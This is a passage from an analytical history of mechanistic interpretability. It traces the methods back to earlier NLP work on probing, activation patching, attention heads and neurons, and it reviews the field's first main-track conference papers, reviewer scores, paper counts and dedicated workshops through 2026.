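Vig and colleagues found similar results in two other models that predict the next word. For BERT, which fills in missing words, the results depended on how the researchers scored the possible endings, and they had no good explanation for some of the differences between models. They also studied only one behaviour. But they used interventions to find which parts of a language model were responsible for it, several years before this became a routine experiment in mechanistic interpretability.

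In the other paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether BERT uses a specific, simple algorithm to determine whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses this, because children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers either. The algorithm solves every such problem by working out the relation between the two nouns, storing it, and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

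After standard training, BERT answered 94.4% of the problems without "not" correctly but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was almost always ignoring the negation. After extra training on negated examples, it answered 90.0% of the problems with "not" correctly, on nouns it had never seen in a negated example. Geiger and colleagues then looked for the stored relation at 36 places in the network. Probes found it with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of them, which was too many to show where BERT used it.

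They chose one promising place in BERT and swapped the activations there between examples. If BERT stores the relation there and relies on it, an activation from a problem with the opposite relation should flip the answer, and one from a problem with the same relation should leave it unchanged. They made about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples in a dataset of 2,678. BERT behaved exactly like the algorithm on subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since it would be expected to produce fewer than 10⁻⁸ subsets of more than 20 examples. But the largest subset is less than 4% of the data, so the word "partially" in the title is accurate. BERT may follow the algorithm more widely than they could show, because they tested only one place exhaustively and used a shortcut to search for subsets.

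In 2020 the method had no formal basis, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledged. Geiger later connected it to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Here the simple model is the algorithm and the detailed one is the network. The algorithm is a faithful simplification if matching changes to both have matching effects.

Saphra and Wiegreffe name these two papers, not the later ROME paper, as the first to apply activation patching to neural networks. Vig and colleagues had suggested that future work follow the effect along particular paths through the network. Circuit researchers took up that problem, using interventions to find a whole group of components and the connections between them, and later automated part of the search.

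### Attention heads and circuits

Attention first appeared in recurrent translation systems. It seemed interpretable without further analysis because researchers could plot its weights, which show how much each position in a text draws on every other position. By 2019, NLP researchers had found attention heads in transformers that followed grammatical relations, with support from both correlations and interventions.

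The same year, NLP researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions, in papers by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter. Wiegreffe later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*. There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Suppose a head at "she" gives most of its weight to "nurse". By the middle layers, the activations at "nurse" also contain information about the surrounding words, so the head may be collecting that instead. Later layers may also not use the information it collects. NLP researchers responded partly by developing measures that take the rest of the model into account.

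Intervention is a more direct answer, as the history of one head in GPT-2 shows. In 2019, Vig looked at plots of attention and linked head 10 in layer 5 to coreference, the question of which person a pronoun refers to. In the later causal study, this head was one of the three with the largest effect on the sentences about nurses and farmers. It attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical person. Of the other two heads, one attended to the words just after that person and one to the other person. Vig's reading of the plots had been right about this head, but the intervention was much stronger evidence for it.

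These were still descriptions of single heads, although Vig and colleagues checked whether heads depended on each other. They added up the heads' separate effects and compared the sum with the effect of changing all the heads at once. The two differed by at most 11.3%, so the heads worked mostly independently for gender bias. An induction head, by contrast, relies on an earlier head to copy information about the preceding token. If a researcher disables either head, the prediction fails about as badly as if both were disabled, so the separate effects add up to about twice the joint one. The test that Vig and colleagues used might have revealed that two such heads were connected, but not what one passes to the other.

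Anthropic's explanation of how two attention heads interact was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that it went beyond earlier work, which had catalogued heads with predictable patterns, and that it excited NLP researchers. Their concession is credible because they are otherwise keen to show how much the newcomers repeated.

The idea of a circuit came to language models from computer vision. In the Circuits thread, Olah's team had read the weights between a vision network's neurons to explain how it detects curves. Olah had compared neural networks with computer programs as early as 2015, and Anthropic's first paper on transformers described the work as reverse engineering, like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. By contrast, most of the NLP methods described so far began with activations or outputs, and with a property the researcher already had in mind, such as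 grammatical number or gender.

Some NLP researchers had already looked for algorithms inside networks. Geiger and colleagues tested for one, and in 2018 Hupkes and colleagues had used probes to look for an algorithm's variables inside recurrent networks trained to do arithmetic. Barez and colleagues find an earlier parallel in the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states, from recurrent networks. In these cases researchers either supplied the algorithm or summarised the whole network as a simpler machine. A circuit also specifies which components carry out each step. Some researchers from the NLP tradition now build on the idea of circuits.

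### Single neurons and sparse codes

Researchers studied single neurons in both vision and language models before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. In vision, Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that early layers of an image classifier detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. In 2015 and 2016, Karpathy, Li and their colleagues examined recurrent networks for text by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length, or negation. In 2017, researchers found a neuron that tracked sentiment. By 2019, Dalvi and colleagues could find such neurons automatically by training a probe for a concept and checking which neurons it gave the most weight. Many of the NLP studies included interventions on the neurons to test the findings, though few were designed around them.

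Olah had learned to study neurons one at a time on images, so mechanistic interpretability researchers did not need to get the idea from NLP. Both groups then ran into the same problem, neurons with several unrelated meanings. Mu and Andreas reported it in 2020, and so did *Zoom In*. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues called the apparent meaning of some neurons in BERT an "interpretability illusion".

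When Vig and colleagues overwrote all the neurons at the profession word in small GPT-2, the bias ratio changed by a factor of about 112, just as it did when they changed the word itself. When they overwrote the neurons one at a time, the effects added up to only 4.0. The neurons amplify each other, so a researcher who ranks them individually will miss most of their combined effect. NLP researchers such as Antverg and Belinkov later argued that analysing individual neurons has other serious pitfalls.

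Mechanistic interpretability researchers stood out for how much effort they put into solving the problem of neurons with several meanings. The usual explanation for these neurons is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it has to spread the features across shared neurons. If only a few features are active at once, a sparse autoencoder may be able to separate them.

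NLP researchers were also familiar with sparse codes. Subramanian and colleagues published sparse, interpretable versions of word vectors in 2018, and other NLP researchers kept working on sparsity in the following years. But sparse coding predates both communities' interest in it. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to Olshausen and Field's 1996 research and describe them as a direct continuation of that literature. Mechanistic interpretability researchers probably did not get the idea from NLP, though NLP researchers could reasonably say that they applied it to language first.

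A traditional word vector is the same in every sentence and isn't used in any computation until someone puts it into a larger system, whereas a language model's activations depend on the context and feed into the next layer. By decomposing activations, a researcher can check which features are active in a particular sentence, change one, and observe what the model does. Mechanistic interpretability researchers also worked at a much larger scale, and by mid-2024 they had extracted features from models with billions of parameters.

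Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a sparse autoencoder as a kind of probe that finds concepts without labels. It therefore has the same long-standing weakness as other probes, and researchers need resource-intensive interventions to check its features. Later tests gave researchers more reasons for caution.

### Reading the middle layers as words

A language model converts the activations in its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion too early. If hₗ is the activation at layer l and W is the matrix that the model normally uses at the end, then

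pₗ = softmax(W hₗ)

gives a probability for each token, as if the model had stopped at layer l (leaving out a rescaling step that most models apply first). For the sequence "A B A", a researcher could compute this at every layer and see where "B" first becomes the favourite.

Unlike most of these methods, the logit lens first appeared outside academic papers. An author writing as nostalgebraist described it online in 2020, and the academic papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite for it are from 2022 and later. Saphra and Wiegreffe count it as a descendant of probing, in a line of probes designed to reflect the model's own processing. Like probing, it translates activations into something a person can read. But it has no weights of its own to train, so the objection that the probe may have learned the task does not apply. A later variant, the tuned lens, trains a separate transformation for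 each layer, so the objection applies again.

The logit lens does not establish causes. If "B" becomes the top prediction at layer 8, the lens does not show which component caused this or whether later layers depend on it. Several researchers, including Nanda and Wiegreffe, have criticised it as a largely incomplete causal explanation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers still use it widely, probably because it takes little compute.

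### Inherited, reinvented or new

Similar methods do not prove that one group borrowed from another. In the table, "inherited" means that mechanistic interpretability researchers took up a method that NLP researchers already used, and "reinvented" means that they developed a similar method separately. "New" means new to the study of language models, even if the idea existed elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe and from Barez and colleagues. The two sources are not independent, because Saphra co-authored both and her own research belongs to the NLP tradition.

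| Method | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | inherited | NLP researchers had used them on deep networks since 2016 and had worked out their main weaknesses by 2020 |
| Causal interventions | inherited | activation patching was in use in NLP by 2020, though many later credited it to ROME |
| Descriptions of single attention heads | inherited | NLP researchers had catalogued heads and disputed their meaning by 2019 |
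| Circuits of interacting heads | new | the approach came from vision, and earlier work on language had not explained how one head uses another's output |
| Single-neuron studies | reinvented | Olah's team came to them through vision, while NLP researchers had their own |
| Sparse autoencoders | reinvented | NLP had sparse codes for word vectors by 2018, but their use on the activations of large models was new |
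| Logit lens | new | it appeared online before the academic papers on it, though it belongs to the same family as probes |

Causal interventions are the hardest of these methods to attribute, because a researcher who traced activation patching to ROME might never have heard of Vig or Geiger, even though the method came from their earlier work.

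## How did mechanistic papers enter the main track, and how many are there now?

Mechanistic papers began to enter the main track in late 2022, at first one or two at a time. Several of the early ones offered something that researchers outside the field could use or recognise, such as a way to edit the facts a model has learned or an explanation of why networks sometimes generalise suddenly. By 2025 there were about 100 such papers a year, probably a little under 1% of the papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

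The five papers in this table were among the first. The conference totals come from *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of how the leading AI conferences have grown.

| Paper | Conference | All papers there that year | Earlier public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing facts in GPT (ROME) | NeurIPS 2022 | 2,674 | preprint, February 2022 |
| Indirect-object circuit | ICLR 2023 | 1,576 | workshop paper, NeurIPS 2022 |
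| Grokking on modular addition | ICLR 2023 | 1,576 | forum post with a code notebook |
| Automated circuit discovery | NeurIPS 2023 | 3,229 | preprint, April 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders | ICLR 2024 | 2,261 | preprint, September 2023 |

### Where a model keeps a fact

In the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov looked for where a language model stores a fact. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", first normally and then with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the model lost the answer "Seattle". In further runs they kept the noise but restored some of the activations from the normal run, and checked whether "Seattle" came back. This is a form of activation patching, which NLP researchers had used since 2020. The decisive activations were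 in the middle MLP layers, at the position of the subject's name.

They then tested this finding by changing facts. An MLP layer contains a matrix W. It turns a vector k, which stands for the subject, into a vector Wk, which carries what the model associates with that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers computed a vector v* that leads the model to answer "Paris" and replaced W with

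W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ,

where k* is the vector for "Space Needle" and uᵀk* = 1. Multiplying out gives W′k* = v*, so the layer now returns the new association. They chose u to disturb other subjects as little as possible. The correction is a matrix of rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

An edit of this kind should change the model's answer even when someone rephrases the question, but leave its other facts as they were. The researchers assembled a dataset of more than 20,000 false statements to test both requirements. ROME met both on difficult cases, while the other methods failed at one or the other. A reviewer with no interest in mechanisms could therefore value the paper for its editing method. A successful edit is weaker as evidence of where facts are stored, because changing a layer can change an answer even if the model normally stores the fact elsewhere.

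The researchers claimed less in the conference version than in the first one. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (February 2022) hypothesised that one set of neurons corresponds to "knowing" a fact and another to "saying" a word. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings omits this distinction, and the title replaces "knowledge" with "associations". Reviewers may have prompted the change, or the researchers may have reconsidered on their own.

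### A circuit for finding the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023), presented at ICLR 2023, described a circuit in GPT-2 small that fills in the missing name in sentences with two people. Given "After John and Mary walked to the park, John handed a book to", for example, it supplies "Mary". An induction head alone would find the earlier "to" and copy the word that followed it, "the". The circuit instead identifies the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains.

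In the abstract on ICLR's page for *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues assign these steps to 28 attention heads in seven main classes, though elsewhere they count 26. Both counts are almost a fifth of the model's 144 heads. They believed this was the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour in a language model from end to end.

They also proposed three criteria for judging such an explanation. Let F be the average amount by which the score of "Mary" exceeds the score of "John", M the whole model, and C the circuit, with everything outside it disabled. A circuit is faithful if

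F(C) ≈ F(M),

so that it does the task about as well alone as the full model does. It is complete if, for any group K of its components,

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K).

The second test is harder because a model may contain spare heads that take over when others fail, and a circuit that omits them can match the model until someone removes the usual heads. Finally, a circuit is minimal if each of its components makes a difference in at least one combination.

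By these criteria, the circuit was a good explanation with gaps, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. They had also studied a narrow family of sentences, so the circuit might not explain how the model picks out names in other kinds of text. But the criteria gave reviewers a way to judge a circuit numerically, which Olah's team had not offered in 2020. An earlier version of *Interpretability in the Wild* had appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, and ICLR accepted the paper as a poster.

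### Grokking, from a forum post to ICLR

The other ICLR paper began as Neel Nanda's independent project. He wrote that he started it on holiday because the puzzle gripped him, and that he worked out its relevance to AI safety afterwards.

The puzzle was grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025). A small network that learns arithmetic from a limited set of examples may first memorise them and do badly on new ones. After a long time with no apparent improvement, it suddenly starts to get the new examples right.

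Nanda trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. He then worked out the network's algorithm from its weights.

The network places each number on a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, its first step turns the inputs x and y into cos(wx), sin(wx), cos(wy) and sin(wy). It multiplies these in pairs and combines the products according to the identities

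cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy)

sin(w(x + y)) = sin(wx)cos(wy) + cos(wx)sin(wy).

Finally it gives every possible answer z the score

cos(w(x + y − z)).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 100 + 20 and z = 7, the angle is 113w, which is a whole number of turns, so 7 gets the highest score. Taking the remainder needs no separate step because the circle repeats every 113 steps. With k = 1, though, the neighbouring answers 6 and 8 score about 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network Nanda analysed added up the scores from five frequencies, which separates the right answer from the others more clearly.

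Several observations supported this account. When Nanda rewrote the input weights as a combination of waves, only a few frequencies remained. The neurons fell into five clusters, one for each frequency. A formula with only the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula lowered the network's loss. A rough approximation would be expected to raise the loss, so the simplest explanation is that the remaining 5% was mostly noise.

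Knowing the algorithm, Nanda could follow its growth during training with two new measurements. For "excluded loss", he deleted the parts of the output that depend on cos(w(x + y)) and sin(w(x + y)) and measured the loss on the training examples. Deleting these parts barely changes the loss of a network that has only memorised the examples, but greatly raises it for one that uses the algorithm. For "trig loss", he kept only those parts. The measurements showed progress throughout the long period when nothing seemed to happen.

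| Epochs, roughly | What an outside observer sees | What is happening inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | training loss falls, test loss rises | the network memorises the examples |
| 1,000–9,000 | training loss mostly flat, test loss high | the network relies more and more on the trigonometric algorithm |
| 8,000–13,000 | test loss suddenly falls | the algorithm is completed and the memorised answers disappear |

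Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, probably causes the last step. Once the algorithm works, the weights that store memorised answers add little accuracy but still increase the penalty, so training removes them. The gradual growth is also evidence against the rival hypothesis that a network moves randomly among solutions that fit its examples until it finds one that generalises.

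*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) kept the analysis from Nanda's forum version but used it for a different purpose. Nanda now had four co-authors, including Jacob Steinhardt, an academic at Berkeley. In the forum version, Nanda had treated grokking as an example of a "phase change", an abrupt improvement during training. He had observed phase changes in four toy tasks and suspected that every circuit in a large model forms during one, though he labelled this as speculation. He had also written that grokking itself was probably not relevant to large models, since they rarely see the same text twice.

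The conference abstract starts with a problem many machine learning researchers recognised, that networks acquire new abilities abruptly as they become larger or train for longer. Nanda and colleagues proposed to look for a "progress measure", a quantity that changes smoothly and underlies the sudden jump. *Beyond Progress Measures* traces the term to Barak and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022 in work on another small mathematical task. Grokking became a case study in finding such measures by reverse engineering, and the forum version's overlapping stages became three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

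The ICLR version also gave more prominence to the evidence from ablation. In the abstract, the researchers confirm the algorithm by removing parts of the network's computation before using it to define their measures. The forum post had interactive graphics, notes on how confident Nanda was in each part, and a list of projects for anyone who wanted to join in. The ICLR version was more like an ordinary machine learning paper, with a known problem, a method and a test. This probably made it easier for outsiders to judge, but Nanda had already done most of the work when he posted it on the forum.

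ICLR asks authors to choose the subject area closest to their submission. On OpenReview, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* is under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", which also covers AI safety, fairness, privacy and ethics. This area is a poor fit for a paper about trigonometric identities, but it was the only one that mentioned interpretability.

Later researchers built on the result. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that produces the same outputs with smaller weights. From this they predicted two new effects, "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking", and confirmed both. Liu and colleagues found that they could induce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the network's initial weights. They also observed grokking outside algorithmic tasks.

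Progress measures have been less useful for forecasting. Researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism before going back to earlier snapshots of the network, so they can explain a sudden ability more easily than predict one. Barez and colleagues still regard grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely, which suggests that nobody has yet done anything as thorough for a large language model.

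### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the procedure that earlier researchers had followed. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a measure of success, then used activation patching to find the components responsible. The paper introduced an algorithm, ACDC, that automated this last step.

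ACDC treats the network as a graph. Each attention head or MLP layer is a node, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other. Starting from the network's output and working backwards, the algorithm replaces what passes along each edge with the value from a different prompt. It removes an edge e for good if

D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ.

G is the full network's predictions, H is the predictions of the graph that remains, and D is the difference between two sets of predictions. The threshold τ is how much damage the researcher will tolerate per edge, so a higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

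One test used a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already found by hand. The circuit lets the model complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The earlier researchers had found all 68, which covered all five types of component in the circuit.

ACDC therefore had no false positives in this test, judged against the earlier work. But it could have found every type of component and still missed many individual edges. The manual circuit was the best answer available, but it may also have contained mistakes. Even so, the paper had a form familiar to machine learning reviewers, with an algorithm that recovers a known answer and that others can try to improve on.

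After NeurIPS accepted the paper, Conmy and colleagues announced that they were preparing a new version to fix a bug. The bug concerned the "very low" performance of 16H, apparently one of the methods they had compared with ACDC.

### Sparse autoencoders without a laboratory

The last of the five papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), came from five people with little institutional backing. They listed their affiliations as EleutherAI (an open research group), MATS (a fellowship programme in AI safety), the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour). The first three authors used Gmail addresses. Reviewers at ICLR would not have seen any of this on the submission.

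The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of small language models and compared the resulting features with directions from older methods. To avoid relying on their own impressions, they had a language model read passages where each feature was active and write a description of the feature. A model then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other text, and the feature was scored on the accuracy of those predictions. By this measure, the sparse autoencoders produced more interpretable features than the alternatives. They also returned to the sentences about John and Mary, and reported that their features let them locate the cause of the model's answer more precisely than earlier ways of dividing up the activations.

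In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023), the comparison with independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for separating mixed signals, was not entirely even. One of the researchers said in a forum comment that they had given ICA 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders because they had found no version of it that ran on graphics processors. More data might have improved ICA's results, but he doubted that it would help much, since ICA cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions and so cannot learn rare features. This is a reasonable defence, and it explains why a sparse autoencoder's longer list of directions is an advantage.

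Cunningham and colleagues presented a version of the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. The same team, listed in a different order and so cited as Huben and colleagues, presented it as a poster in ICLR's main track in 2024.

### Orals and spotlights

Two of the five papers received more than an ordinary poster. ICLR's website lists the grokking paper by Nanda and colleagues as an "in-person oral presentation / top 25% paper", OpenReview labels it "notable top 25%", and Nanda called it a spotlight. If "top 25%" is literal, up to about 390 of that year's 1,576 papers could have had this status, making it far less exclusive than an ICML oral in 2026. NeurIPS made the paper by Conmy and colleagues a spotlight in the same year.

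Both came from inside the mechanistic interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by their lead authors, regardless of method. A paper belongs to the community if its lead authors entered the field through it or through AI alignment, and to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers. The ROME paper, the first of the five to enter the main track, is the only one from outside the community.

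### What reviewers thought of the next wave

By autumn 2024, ICLR was receiving many more mechanistic interpretability papers. Alice Rigg, an interpretability researcher, skimmed the titles of about 4,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, looking for words such as "mechanistic", "interpretability" and "sparse". She listed the papers that caught her attention in a public spreadsheet, along with their reviewers' scores. ICLR reviewers give each paper a score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

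Of the first 97 submissions on the list, Rigg marked nine as not about interpretability, and ICLR rejected two without review. The other 86 include work from both communities, and some are not mechanistic in the narrow sense.

| Among 86 submissions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of 6 or more | 26 | 30% |
| One score of 3 or less and another of 8 or more | 19 | 22% |
| Rigg knew who had written it | 27 | 31% |

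The second row shows how often reviewers disagreed outright. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI paper on very large sparse autoencoders, received two 10s, two 8s and a 3, and had the highest average on this part of the list. Sparse autoencoders were fashionable by then, but using them was clearly not enough to get a paper accepted. Reviewers scored 16 submissions with sparse autoencoders in the title, and only three averaged 6 or more. The mean across all 16 was 4.9.

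Rigg's ratings, on a scale up to 3, often differed from the reviewers'. She gave 2.9 to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies the part of a network's activations that these autoencoders fail to reconstruct, but its reviewers gave it an average of 3.5 out of 10. She thought *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of how language models do sums, was "probably bad", and its reviewers gave it 6.6. She marked down another paper partly because "circuit analysis is so 2023", two years after the indirect-object circuit had been new enough for a workshop. Of the ten submissions she rated 2 or higher, four reached an average of 6, so main-track reviewers were evidently not just favouring the papers that people inside the community found exciting.

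The last row of the table suggests that anonymity was weak. Rigg could tell who had written 27 of the submissions, nearly a third, and she labelled several "repost" because she had seen the work before. A reviewer from the same community could have recognised the authors too. Ten of those 27 papers had average scores of 6 or more, compared with 16 of the other 59, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

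This is a single researcher's selection, and reviewers can raise their scores after authors reply, so the figures are not acceptance rates. They are still useful because most counts include only accepted papers.

### How many papers are there?

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues in 2025 and reports growth by a factor of 3.7. If that growth is measured from 2024, there were about 27 such papers that year.

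Suppose the three venues are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. ICML accepted 3,260 papers in 2025. From 2023 to 2024 ICLR grew by 43% and NeurIPS by 25%, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, and the same growth in the following year would bring them to about 3,240 and 5,040 papers. The share of mechanistic papers in 2025 is then

100 / (3,260 + 3,240 + 5,040) ≈ 0.9%.

Even if ICLR and NeurIPS had not grown, the share of mechanistic papers would be only about 1%. In 2024, ICLR and NeurIPS alone had 6,297 papers, so 27 mechanistic papers would be at most 0.4%. The share therefore seems to have at least doubled in a year, which the growth of the conferences cannot explain. Some of the increase may be relabelling.

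Searching for the phrase gives smaller numbers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. The 2024 total is lower than the 27 above, even though Scopus covers far more than three conferences. This is likely partly because they searched in April 2025, when Scopus may not have contained all of the 2024 proceedings. A keyword search also misses work that uses other names, but both counts show a similar trend.

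*Position* (2026) argues for putting interpretability research on firmer theoretical foundations. It used a language model to read interpretability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and answer a list of questions about each, including whether the paper claims to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability. This method finds papers that a keyword search would miss, but it still depends on how researchers describe their own work.

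As a check, they applied the same procedure to two more specialised conferences in 2025. Papers related to interpretability or explainability of any kind made up 5.5% of the total at ACL (108 of 1,978) and 2.8% at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference (79 of 2,871). Mechanistic papers were a larger fraction of the interpretability work at ACL than at CVPR. Circuit analysis started with images, but by 2025 it was better established among language researchers.

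*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* also forecasts 300 to 500 mechanistic papers a year by 2027. That would require annual growth of 73% to 124%, much slower than in the most recent year. It argues that demand for explanations will persist as language models become larger and more consequential, so the topic should grow for longer than most fashions in the field. But the forecast relies heavily on one year of very fast growth from a small base. If the three conferences grew by 30% a year, 300 to 500 papers would be 1.5% to 2.6% of their programmes in 2027.

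## What do the dedicated workshops show?

The dedicated workshops show that mechanistic interpretability has a large community and that the people who select workshops for NeurIPS and ICML think it deserves a dedicated day. They are weaker evidence of what other machine learning researchers think of it. The main workshop series has met three times, at ICML in July 2024, NeurIPS in December 2025 and ICML in July 2026.

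The 2024 workshop was the first academic one under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Neel Nanda, one of its organisers, took it as a sign that the field had already gained legitimacy. Earlier workshops had covered other work on explaining models. NLP researchers had been meeting at BlackboxNLP since 2018, and Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls running a workshop on explainable AI with five colleagues at NeurIPS 2023.

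### Three workshops in two years

Seven people organised the first workshop, held in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, but most of the others were academics: Fazl Barez at Oxford, Max Tegmark at MIT, Mor Geva at Tel Aviv University, and Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin, both doctoral students at Berkeley. The seventh organiser, Atticus Geiger, came from NLP, as did Geva.

On the website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), the organisers wrote that industry and academia were working relatively separately, with slightly different notation and terminology. They wanted to bring the two together, and their programme included speakers from both. David Bau, one of the researchers behind ROME, gave the opening talk, and Chris Olah gave the last one remotely. Naomi Saphra, whose critical history of the word "mechanistic" came out the same year, sat on the panel with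 Geiger, Arthur Conmy and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI.

The organisers accepted 93 papers from what they later said were more than 140 submissions, an acceptance rate of at most about two thirds. They awarded five prizes. The first, worth $1,000, went to a paper on the geometry of concepts in language models. Judging by their titles, at least two of the other prize-winning papers examined the field's assumptions. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* came third, and a paper on the problems that counterfactuals pose for interpreting networks received an honourable mention.

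The series did not hold a workshop at ICML in 2025, but ICML hosted a related one that July. Its title did not include "mechanistic", so a search for that word would miss it. The workshop had a panel on "actionable interpretability" and more than 80 posters. Many posters used sparse autoencoders, probes or steering vectors. Others belonged to older kinds of explainable AI, such as a method for explaining changes in predictions about hospital patients.

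The second workshop took place in San Diego on 7 December 2025. NeurIPS lists twelve organisers, five of whom had organised the first. Sarah Wiegreffe, Saphra's co-author, was one of the new organisers. The website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) lists a slightly different committee, which includes people from the AI safety organisations FAR.AI, METR and MATS. The keynote speakers were Olah, Been Kim of Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann, who co-founded the research organisation Transluce. Kim and Schwettmann had both spoken at ICML's interpretability workshop in July.

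By then mechanistic interpretability was established enough that the organisers of another workshop, CogInterp, defined theirs partly by contrast with it. At CogInterp, held at NeurIPS on the same day, they wanted to use cognitive science to help describe the cognitive processes that lie between a model's behaviour and its mechanisms.

*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 meeting, puts the San Diego workshop's attendance at over 600. A company blog post by IntuitionLabs gives about 26,382 registrants for the whole conference, so roughly 2.3% of them attended the workshop. That is more than twice the field's share of main-track papers in 2025, about 0.9%. The comparison somewhat favors the field, because anyone curious could walk in and proposers have a reason to quote a high figure.

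The third workshop was in Seoul on 10 July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed its programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches to the research, which suggests that the workshop no longer needed to introduce the field.

### What the calls for papers admitted

The first call for papers described mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering the algorithms inside a network into a form people can understand. It asked for new techniques, close studies of particular components, work on how networks pack many features into few neurons, practical applications, ways to automate the analysis, and basic science. It also asked whether the field could win a "fair fight" on a real task against simpler methods, such as linear probes and fine-tuning.

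A year later, in July 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) used a much wider definition, inviting any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This definition covers linear probes, which the first call had treated as a baseline to beat. The organisers had moved from something close to the narrow technical sense of the term to the broad technical sense, two of the four senses that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish.

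In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), an email sent just before the deadline, the organisers advertised an "expanded scope". The main additions were replications and critiques. The 2024 call had already welcomed negative results, software, datasets, tutorials and position pieces, and it admitted anything else whose authors could argue convincingly that it moved the field forward. The expansion may therefore have affected fewer papers than the wording suggests.

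The organisers set a stricter rule in the same email. Authors could submit inconclusive work if they documented its strengths and weaknesses, but the organisers would not accept papers that played down or left out significant limitations. Reviewers would also judge whether others could reproduce the results. Olsson and colleagues had wanted a norm of publishing suggestive evidence about induction heads before it was conclusive. The rule allowed authors to submit such evidence if they were frank that it was inconclusive.

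The organisers also relaxed their policy on work that had appeared elsewhere. All three workshops were non-archival. In 2024, authors could submit papers under review elsewhere, but not papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) explicitly invited papers accepted at ICML's main conference, along with papers under review at NeurIPS. This makes the meeting better, because attendees can see the year's strongest work in one place, but it also means that the 2024 and 2026 submission counts are not directly comparable.

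### How large was the 2026 workshop?

The available figures for 2026 are second-hand and conflict. Online posts relayed by an aggregator reported about 800 submissions and just under 200 acceptances, an acceptance rate of about 25%. But someone who replied to the posts recalled a rate of 44% from the notification email. At least one of these three numbers must be wrong, so the size of the workshop is uncertain.

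| Figures taken as correct | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Submissions compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 submissions, 200 accepted | 800 | 200 | 25% | 5.7 times |
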